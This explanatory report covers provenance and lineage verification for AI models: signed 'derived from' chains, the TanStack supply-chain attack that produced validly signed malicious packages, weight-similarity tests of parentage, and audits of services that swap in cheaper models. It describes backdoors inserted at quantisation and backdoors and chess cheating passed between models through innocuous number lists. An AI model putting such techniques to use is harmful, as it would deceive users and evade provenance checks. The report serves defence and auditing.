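In Sharif's proposed attestation chain, the training-data record contains one Merkle root for all the documents, along with their number and licences. A developer can use the root to prove that a particular document was in the listed collection without revealing the rest, but the root doesn't prove that the training run used that collection and nothing else. The next record gives the hash of the weights. A quantisation record then gives the hashes of the original and quantised weights, the name and hash of the tool, and the rounding error in each layer of the model.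 Unusually large errors could indicate tampering, although a targeted change can be small enough to escape this check.

Sharif's March 2026 draft doesn't fully cover the payment model. It has no separate record for fine-tuning, and its record for the weights has no field for a parent model. The firm could record that it trained the model on its invoices, but not the hash of the base model it started from.

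### The payment model's chain

Fine-tuning and quantising both changed the weight files, so the publisher's signature is no longer valid for the file the provider received, though it is still valid for the firm's stored copy of the base model. To link the two files, the firm needs a signed "derived from" statement for each step, containing the hashes of the file before and after that step.

| Step | Hash before | Hash after | Other entries | Who can sign truthfully |
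|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | Base model | Data, code and settings | Publisher |
| Fine-tuning | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Hash of the invoices, code and settings | Firm |
| Quantising | Fine-tuned model | Quantised model | Tool, build settings, number formats and calibration file | Firm |
| Delivery | Quantised model | Quantised model | Time of receipt | Provider |

A verifier starts from the quantised model and works backwards. At each step, the "hash before" must equal the "hash after" in the previous row, and each signature must belong to a party the verifier trusts for that step.

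Only whoever ran a step has seen both its input and output files. The publisher has never seen the firm's fine-tuned model, and the provider has seen only the finished file, so neither can vouch for the quantising. An outside auditor could sign only after watching or repeating the step. Within the firm, an employee with access to the key could still sign a false statement. It would be better if the system that runs the quantising tool wrote and signed the statement automatically, under an identity that employees can't use themselves.

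Many users download a model that someone else has quantised. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this person is usually not the original developer. Signing the quantised file alone would prove who published it, but a dishonest quantiser could insert a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. Liu and Tsai want the quantiser to sign a list of everything that went into the quantisation, so that others can repeat it and compare hashes.

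### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, an intruder took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages from TanStack, an open-source project whose code many web applications use (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). All 84 carried valid signed provenance that named TanStack's real repository and release process.

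TanStack tested and released its code on a hosted platform, where one of its automated checks ran code proposed by outsiders with more access than it should have had. The intruder used this, rather than a stolen password or long-lived key, to plant altered files in storage that the release process shared. When a maintainer next started a release, the altered files ran inside it and took the short-lived token that identified the process. Because the token was genuine, Sigstore issued genuine certificates.

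The malware then stole credentials from its victims and used them to infect other projects. By the end of the day, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 packages, including Mistral AI's official JavaScript package for using its models. The attack also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that Mandiant, an outside investigator, found no evidence of tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

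Unit 42 called this the first documented case of a worm publishing malicious packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry, with valid SLSA Level 3 provenance. In its own analysis, SLSA agrees that the signatures were valid but disputes that the provenance met Level 3. At that level, a build must not be able to plant files in storage that another build uses, influence a later build's environment, or reach the platform's signing secrets. The TanStack intrusion involved all three, and npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but Unit 42's account describes the same shared storage and exposed token, so the facts support SLSA's position.

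The correction would have been little help to someone installing a package that day, because the provenance named the build platform but not the level it met. The user would have had to find that out separately.

A valid signature is evidence of where a file came from, not of what its maker intended or what the file will do. The TanStack record was accurate because the project's release process did build those packages. If an intruder planted files in the firm's quantising system in the same way, the provider would receive a malicious model with the firm's valid signature and a "derived from" statement that named the right parent.

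### Isolation, policy and outside checks

According to SLSA, a build platform that met Level 3 would have stopped this intrusion because the planted files could not have reached the release process. For the firm, Level 3 means running the quantising job on a clean machine that shares no storage with other jobs, and keeping the signing identity in a separate service that the job cannot reach. This isolation still requires trust. On GitHub, the platform TanStack used, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared build procedure, which shifts trust to whoever controls that procedure and could therefore compromise every project that uses it.

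In a second case three weeks later, on 1 June 2026, an intruder used a Red Hat employee's account to push malicious code into several repositories without review, as Unit 42 reports. At least 32 packages built from that code had valid provenance. Isolation would not have prevented this, because the source itself was malicious and even a perfectly isolated builder would have built it faithfully. SLSA version 1.2 has a separate track for source code, which records who proposed a change and whether someone reviewed it. A recipient whose policy required that record would probably have rejected the Red Hat packages.

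Policies that check only build provenance can miss attacks. A rule that accepts packages only from the expected builder, repository and release process is useful against impostors, but the TanStack packages would have passed it. The release runs that produced them failed because a test caught a problem, yet the packages were published anyway. According to SLSA, standard tools do not check for this, and an alert on packages from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

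In independent rebuilding, someone else builds the same source on separate machines and compares the result with the published file, which gives the recipient evidence from outside the compromised system. The files planted in TanStack's storage would not have been on those machines, so the rebuilt packages would have differed from the malicious ones. This works only if untampered builds of the same source produce identical files. According to figures that Liu and Tsai cite, over 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, meet this condition after about a decade of work.

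### How far a trained model can be rebuilt

Quantising is the step most like an ordinary build, and Liu and Tsai examined whether others could repeat it. They checked the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantising under known conditions. The format has no field for the processor type or the settings used to compile the quantising tool. For 148 of the repositories, the missing build details were the only gap, because the original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available. That figure is an upper bound because Liu and Tsai counted the parent model's public weights as the source for a fine-tuned model.

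They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. They reproduced one using only what the model card disclosed. With two further details, they reproduced seven exactly on x86 processors and five on arm64 processors.

The first detail was the number format of each block of weights. A label such as "4-bit" doesn't give the format of every block, because publishers keep some at higher precision. The second was a compiler setting that affects rounding. When a program computes a × b + c, it can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations together and round once. The two results may differ in the last digit. Quantising software searches for the best scale for each small group of weights, so this difference can make it choose another scale and change the stored numbers. In a separate test, Liu and Tsai turned off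 the combined operation and got identical files from both types of processor, in all four formats they tried. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.06 per cent, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

The eighth file came from an older version of the software, whose output also depended on the processor's instruction set. None of the six configurations tried reproduced it.

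Calibration was harder to repeat. Many quantising tools first run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most, and save the estimates in a calibration file. Liu and Tsai ran the same software version on the same text, but none of the 186 sets of estimates matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005 per cent, yet the new file changed 141 of the 335 blocks in the quantised model. The firm should therefore keep its calibration file and put the file's hash in the quantising statement, so that an auditor can use the original.

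If such small differences matter in calibration, training should be much harder to repeat. It involves far more arithmetic, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can build up. An outsider would also need the publisher's data, code and hardware, and for a large base model the money to run the training again. An outsider cannot rebuild the payment model's base exactly, because its training data is undisclosed.

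The firm's fine-tuning is a smaller job, so an auditor with the invoices, code, settings and similar hardware could repeat it. But the resulting weights might differ slightly, and a hash comparison can't distinguish a slight difference from a large one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof of the training that a verifier could check without repeating the training or seeing the data. It adds that checking the training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

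Even an exact rebuild cannot reveal a fault that was already in the source. If the fine-tuned model misbehaved only once quantised, the firm could quantise it honestly and the auditor could reproduce the same hash, but both would have the same harmful file. An auditor of the payment model can confirm the quantising by rebuilding it, but has only the signed statements of the publisher and the firm for the earlier steps, unless the weights contain some evidence of their origin.

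## Checking a claim about which model another was derived from

A model's weights contain evidence of their origin. Fine-tuning, pruning, merging and quantising all leave much of the original numerical pattern in place, and anyone who has both models' weights can look for it. A verifier can therefore test a lineage certificate's claim about a model's parent without relying on the signer.

### What a model inherits

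Licence terms are one reason to ask about a model's ancestry. Permissive licences allow almost any reuse, as long as each user passes on the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8 per cent of models labelled with such a licence came without its text. Only 27.59 per cent of models trained on datasets with the proper notices kept those notices. They warn that people who reuse these models may have no valid permission. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. A derived model may therefore be labelled with a licence that grants rights an ancestor's licence did not.

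Knowing a model's ancestry also helps people find its flaws. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out that a model implicitly inherits its ancestors' training data, so a known bias in an ancestor is a reason to look for the same bias in its descendants.

Some traits can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They found it when teacher and student came from the same base model but not when, for example,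 GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

Later experiments transferred more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student from the same base model, trained only on the teacher's number lists, answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and to none with male names. After training on number lists, another student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of chess games, up from 10.9 per cent before.

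Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it in a small model while training all the weights.

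Tang and colleagues also found some transfer, though much weaker, between models that did not share a base. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the share was 19 per cent and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction.

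Suppose the firm in the payment example uses another model to write practice invoices for fine-tuning the payment model. If that other model has a backdoor and shares a base with the payment model, the backdoor might pass to the payment model through invoices that look harmless to every reader. A lineage certificate should therefore name the models that generated training data, as well as those whose weights the developer started from.

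### The parent field on Hugging Face

Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parent in the "base_model" field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Horwitz and colleagues found that, when the platform hosted about 1.5 million models, fewer than 30 per cent named a parent. Some of the others presumably had no parent, because their developers had trained them from scratch. *modelDNA* cites Horwitz and colleagues for the claim that over 60 per cent of models document no parentage, but that figure is the share of models with no documentation at all.

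Horwitz and colleagues want researchers to work out the undocumented links between models. They propose a Model Atlas, a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow is a change of weights, such as fine-tuning or quantising. Their first version covers about 63,000 models, all from the documented part of the platform. Mapping the rest would require methods that infer parentage from the models themselves.

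Developers rarely make such checks today. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 60 per cent of developers who publish models on Hugging Face verified a base model by reading the platform's tags and model cards, and 48 per cent considered the publisher's reputation. Most of these developers were therefore checking the parent model's identity against self-reported data, which a dishonest publisher could falsify.

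### Comparing weights directly

Training usually starts from random numbers. Two models with different random starts end up with largely unrelated weights, even if their developers use the same data and the models behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes the base model's weights only slightly.

The simplest way to measure the resemblance is cosine similarity. A program multiplies the two models' weights position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For example, the weights (3, −1, 2) have a similarity of 0.999 with (3.1, −0.9, 2) and 0 with (−1, 2, 2.5). Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B with the original and found a similarity of 0.998. The same copy scored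 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Cosine similarity works only when two models' weights line up position by position. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a cruder measure that also works for models of different sizes. In each layer, they calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices, which control how the model relates words to one another. This gives each model four curves, running from the first layer to the last. They rescale the curves, stretch the shorter ones if the models have different numbers of layers, and calculate how closely each curve correlates with its counterpart in the other model.

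Yoon and colleagues tested the method on models whose origins are documented. For instance, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B has almost the same curves as the Llama model it came from. But a curve with a few dozen points contains far less information than billions of weights, so unrelated models can have moderately similar curves. Most pairs in their comparison of 12 models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

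### A test with exact p-values

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models would score at least as high. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate this probability, called a p-value, under the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights.

The test works because the order of a layer's hidden units, the small computing elements inside it, is arbitrary. Shuffling the units together with their connections doesn't change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues shuffle one model 99 times and measure its distance from the other model each time. If the two models are independent, the original order is one more random order, so it has a one in 100 chance of being the closest. If it is the closest, the p-value is 0.01.

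Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take an enormous number of shuffles, so the researchers also devised a faster version. A program pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. In related models, units tend to pair with the unit in the same position, such as unit 1 with unit 1, while in independent models the pairing is random. The program calculates a p-value for each layer from how closely the order of the units agrees, then combines these p-values.

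Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent (below 10<sup>−307</sup>). One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text) after Llama 2. The unrelated pairs they list for Llama 2 had unremarkable p-values, such as 0.16 and 0.60. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the version of the test that compares weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so shared data alone did not produce a false match.

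These p-values are exact if the training method for one of the two models treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. For models with different architectures, Zhu and colleagues offer another test that compares how hidden units respond to the same text. Its results are not guaranteed to be exact p-values, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The test could also identify which layers Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B.

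Neither test shows whether one model is the other's parent or both came from a common ancestor.

### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, start from the fact that in nearly all current language models, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The block computes this correction with an input matrix, W<sub>in</sub>, and an output matrix, W<sub>out</sub>. Their product, the square matrix M = W<sub>out</sub>W<sub>in</sub>, does not depend on the order of the hidden units between them.

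In trained models, the numbers on the diagonal of M become unusually large in total, usually with a negative sign. This happens in unrelated models too, so it would make them look related. Thakur and Khoury remove it by subtracting the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder R, scaled to length 1, is the block's "centred residual signature". A program finds the best match between the two models' blocks and averages the cosine similarity of the matched blocks' signatures. On small GPT-2 models, centring cut the false resemblance between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

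Thakur and Khoury tested 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Among the GPT-2-style pairs, the lowest-scoring descendant, which had 70 per cent of its weights pruned, scored 0.855, and the highest-scoring unrelated model scored 0.004. Plain cosine similarity also separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in both groups, so the signature adds little accuracy for undisguised models.

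They then compared Llama 2 with ten public models. Two fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which had gone through much more training, scored 0.336. None of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004. The test requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width. Like Zhu and colleagues' tests, it does not show which model came first.

### modelDNA and the recipe of a merged model

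Most of these methods exist as research code, but Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA as a tool that anyone can run on a public model. In about two minutes, it downloads between 100 and 300 megabytes of samples from a model whose full file is about 15 gigabytes. It compares the samples with a database of 37 base models, using cosine similarity, per-layer curves and two other measures. It reports a match if it estimates at least a 90 per cent probability of descent, and suggestive but inconclusive evidence if the estimate is between 50 and 90 per cent.

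In its main test, on real models whose makers had documented the parent, modelDNA identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and reported no match among 107 unrelated pairs. The highest-scoring unrelated pair got 0.66, which is in the "suggestive" range. In a separate trial, modelDNA failed to match SOLAR-10.7B to its parent because the two had different numbers of layers. SOLAR's developers had made it by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

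modelDNA can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods set each new weight to a weighted average of the parents' weights at that position, or something close to it. Because modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, the merged model's samples are the same weighted average of the parents' samples. It estimates the proportions by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

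The parents usually share a base and are nearly identical, so a direct fit gives unstable answers. modelDNA therefore requires the proportions to add up to one, which is equivalent to comparing each model's differences from the base. Take just two positions in each model:

| Model | Weights | Difference from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.20, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| Parent A | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.10, 0 |
| Parent B | 0.20, 0.40 | 0, −0.10 |
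| Merged model | 0.26, 0.46 | 0.06, −0.04 |

The merged model's difference is 0.6 times A's plus 0.4 times B's, so the merge was 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B. With real models, the tool makes the same calculation from about 500,000 sampled weights for each type of matrix.

The creator of Monarch-7B had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labelled the result "ambiguous". Two of the parents were so similar, and the merging method had added so much noise, that it could not rule out an ordinary fine-tune. The tool also needs a list of possible parents. In one trial the list included a model's grandparents but not its parent, and the tool assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44, a figure that describes distant ancestry rather than how the model was made.

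### False positives across 2.9 million repositories

The published error rates are low, but most come from small samples.

| Test | Sample | Related pairs found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 210 pairs | 69 of 69 | Depends on the p-value cutoff |
| Thakur and Khoury, GPT-2 | 45 pairs | 21 of 21 | 0 of 24 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 120 pairs | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares five methods on a shared benchmark, with each set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated model pairs. Yoon and colleagues' curves detected 99.2 per cent of the related pairs, Zhang and Goldstein's method detected all of them, and the weakest method detected 37.4 per cent.

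Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories. If someone tested them all for descent from one base model that almost none of them came from, a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 29,000. False matches are more likely when each model is compared with many possible parents. If each comparison with modelDNA's 37 bases had a 1 per cent chance of a false match, and the errors were independent, about 31 per cent of unrelated models would match at least one base by accident.

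A flag is also less likely to be correct when false claims are rare. Suppose 10,000 publishers say they trained their models from scratch and 100 of them are lying. A test that catches every liar and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 100 dishonest publishers and 99 honest ones, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

A test that gives no false positives in 107 pairs could still have a true false positive rate of almost 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Thakur and Khoury set their cutoff at the highest score among known independent models. With seven such models, this guarantees only a p-value of 1/8 or less.

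Zhu and colleagues' test is better suited to large searches because its p-values for related models are very small. With a p-value cutoff of one in a billion, a search of 2.9 million unrelated models against one base should produce about 0.003 false matches, and the test would still have found all 69 related pairs in their sample. This holds only if the assumption about training is true and the models have matching architectures.

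### Disputed parentage

In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues published evidence that Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese technology company Huawei, was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei's technical report described training on 13 trillion tokens. The correlations between the two models' curves ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 across the four attention matrices and averaged 0.927. Huawei denied deriving the model from Qwen, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, and the researchers' code repository later went offline.

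The average was well above the 0.3 to 0.7 that Yoon and colleagues found for most pairs. But correlations within the Qwen family ran from 0.4 to 0.9, so the curves alone do not cleanly separate related from unrelated models. A sample of 12 models is also too small to show how often independent models would reach 0.927. The same method later did well on Zhang and Goldstein's larger comparison, which makes the finding more credible. The finding is good evidence of a link, although a p-value from a direct comparison of the weights would be stronger.

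A similar dispute arose in June 2024 over Llama3-V, a model that can interpret images. Bin Adil and Aamir say that investigators showed it to be largely copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, while Zhang and Goldstein name a different MiniCPM version as the source. To gather part of the evidence, investigators showed Llama3-V rare oracle-bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and checked whether it gave the corresponding modern characters. An unusual skill shared by two models can reveal a connection, but it does not by itself show whether weights were copied or the models shared training data.

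Comparing weights gave a clearer result for Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Llama 2-70B and got a p-value too small for the computer to represent. Two other models with the same architecture gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. This establishes that Miqu and Llama 2 are related, but showing that Llama 2 was the ancestor also requires the history of the two models.

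### Distilled and closed models

Distillation leaves no trace of the teacher in the student's weights if the student starts from random weights. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models. Yet the student may have learned most of what it does from the teacher, and the teacher's publisher may have forbidden distillation. To check for distillation, a verifier has to rely on the developer's records or on tests of the models' outputs.

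All the weight tests also need the weights of both models, so outsiders cannot run them on a model that a company offers only as an online service. People can defeat some of the tests by disguising a model's weights.

### Testing a signed certificate

A test is most useful when it checks one claim that a certificate already makes. If the firm has signed a statement that its model is "derived from" a named base, an auditor need only compare those two files, which avoids the many accidental matches that come from searching millions of models. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves a strong resemblance to the base, so a negative result, such as a p-value of 0.4, would also be a serious reason to doubt the firm's statement.

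| Claim in the certificate | What a weight test can add |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from this base | A match supports the claim, and no match casts doubt on it |
| Merged from these parents | An estimate of each parent's share |
| Trained from scratch | A match with an older model contradicts the claim, but no match proves little |
| Trained on another model's outputs | Nothing about the outputs, but it can show whether the two models share a base |

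The publisher's claim to have trained the base model from scratch is the weakest entry in the payment model's lineage. The firm could check the base model with modelDNA before building on it. If nothing matched, the firm would know only that the tool had found no link to the 37 models in its database, and the SOLAR case shows that the tool can miss a real link.

To check the firm's own steps, the auditor should compare the base with the fine-tuned model as it was before quantisation, because rounding to 4 bits or fewer changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. modelDNA would probably find the right base from the quantised file, but it could not tell whether the firm had fine-tuned that base or only compressed it. Even comparing the full-precision files would not show that the firm had trained on the invoices it listed.

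Whoever runs the test should sign the result and attach it to the certificate, along with the hashes of both files, the tool's version, the score, the cutoff and the range of scores for unrelated models. Others can then repeat the comparison. A model hub could run the test and sign the result when a publisher uploads a model. At two minutes per test, about five machines could test 100,000 new models a month.

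If the result contradicts the certificate, the hub or the buyer should hold the model back and ask the issuer for an explanation before accusing anyone. The firm may have named the wrong version of its base by mistake, or changed the number of layers in a way the tool cannot handle. The firm could settle the question by giving the auditor its training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which would show how the weights changed step by step from those of the named base.

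## Testing from outside whether a service runs the model it names

An auditor needs both files to compare two models' weights. A customer of an online service sends a prompt and has to judge from the text that comes back whether the named model wrote it. The firm in the payment example is in this position with its provider, although, unlike most customers, it has its own copy of the model it delivered.

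Services have a strong incentive to cheat. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a million input tokens cost $5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. A service that charged for the first and ran the second would keep almost all of the difference.

Asking the model for its name doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models named at most their family and developer, and gave their size or quantisation correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. Even the family name became unreliable when a system prompt told other models that they were Llama.

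### Substitutions, updates and honest differences

A service's answers can differ from those of the named model for several reasons.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Full substitution | Every request goes to a cheaper model |
| Partial substitution | One request in ten goes to a cheaper model |
| Quantised version | The named model runs with 4-bit weights |
| Silent update | The service changes the weights and keeps the name |
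| Honest difference in serving | The service uses another temperature, default instruction or type of processor |

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Customers rarely know which temperature a service uses, or whether it adds its own instructions.

Whether quantisation is a breach depends on what the service promised. The firm delivered a quantised file, so the provider should run exactly that file without compressing it further.

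Providers that run the same model often differ in detectable ways. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers that offered the same open-weight model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantisation and low-level software. A test that flags every difference would therefore wrongly flag many providers that run the right model.

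### An audit of unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it, often to customers in countries that the developers do not serve. They found the services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

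The researchers audited three of the services in depth, testing eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one service). They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 endpoints (45.83 per cent), the closest match was not the model the service named. At three more, the closest match was the named model, but the answers were unusually different from those of the official service.

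Errors in the tool are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried LLMmap on six endpoints they set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. But it may have named the wrong substitute in some cases. It matched the "GPT-5" sold by two of the resellers to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet both services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model of that size should have done far worse. In two other cases it matched the service to a larger model than the one named, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and that swap would not obviously save the reseller money.

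Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest fall in quality, even though it passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. It answered 83.82 per cent of medical-exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through each reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model but cut the reasoning it does before answering, though they could not confirm this. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a separate audit for such cuts.

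Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that a mismatch does not show what the operator intended. Eleven of the 17 services ran on open-source software for pooling and reselling access, so a reseller might have bought access from someone else who had swapped the model.

Other surveys found similar variation. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to many developers' models through one account. Among those that offered GPT-5, the share of answers that a classifier recognised as GPT-5's ranged from 13 to 97 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for OpenAI's own service. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, and six of those flagged offered Claude models. None of these surveys sampled the market at random, so their figures do not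 show how common substitution is.

The surveys also differ on whether paying more helps. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that price did not predict loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers on seven platforms and flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on five of the cheap tiers but only one of the expensive ones. Their comparison is more convincing because it holds the platform and the model constant.

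### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, uses questions that the genuine model always answers in the same way and other models often answer differently.

1. The auditor has the genuine model propose obscure numerical facts, then asks for each fact again under different settings. The auditor keeps the questions that always get the same answer, even a wrong one.
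2. The auditor asks the remaining questions once more, measures how often the genuine model departs from its recorded answers, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate.
3. The auditor puts the questions to the suspect service and flags it if it departs from the recorded answers more often than the limit can plausibly explain.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, differed from its own recorded answers 1.3 per cent of the time. One platform that claimed to sell this model differed from them 43.8 per cent of the time, and the test flagged it. Another platform differed 2.7 per cent of the time and passed.

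In tests by Fang and colleagues, KBF caught all 155 full substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials, or in 28 later ones with newer models, but 44 trials are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6 per cent. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost 67 cents.

Partial substitution was harder to detect. In simulations, KBF detected it 95 per cent of the time only when the service sent at least 15 to 34 per cent of requests to a budget model, or 22 to 55 per cent to a model of the same class.

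Other methods ask the model to make random choices. Language models are bad at this, and each picks certain numbers, letters and colours more often than others. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send a service 250 queries in total, using five such questions, for between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. They then compare the pattern of choices with the genuine model's. They report high detection rates for full substitution, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. However, the right model can fail the test if its settings are changed, and the result does not show why it failed.

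IRIS, the method of Zhang, Zhang and Qin, also estimates what share of requests a service diverts to another model. With 80 requests and 30 per cent of them diverted, it detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of cases without substitution. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models they tried, which they set aside as too hard to distinguish, often because the two models were closely related.

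### Comparing two collections of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, need no special questions. They collect answers to the same prompts from the genuine model and from the service, and test whether both sets could have come from the same source. To compare two answers, a program counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

D = (average match within the genuine set) + (average match within the service's set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

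Suppose two genuine answers match in 12 places on average, two of the service's answers match in 14, and a genuine answer and one of the service's match in 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If both sets came from the same model under the same settings, D would be close to 0. The program shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time to find out how large it might be by chance.

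With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting a quantised or watermarked version, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. An auditor can also use the test to look for unannounced updates by comparing a service's answers today with its answers a month ago.

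Cai and colleagues had less success with quantised models. The same test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. They also trained classifiers to tell a quantised model's text from the original's, but these were right 48 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

### False alarms from changed settings

Tests that compare style or word choice can mistake a change of settings for a change of model. Fang and colleagues ran several methods on five models under six combinations of temperature, standing instructions and added documents.

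| Method | False alarms | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

Model Equality Testing caught every substitution here because it flagged almost everything. Fang and colleagues compared their own method with rival methods they had adapted, and those rivals have performed better in other tests. On endpoints set up by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, Model Equality Testing had a false-alarm rate of 4.67 per cent and missed 18.67 per cent of substitutions. Still, a customer who doesn't know a service's settings should expect results closer to those in the table.

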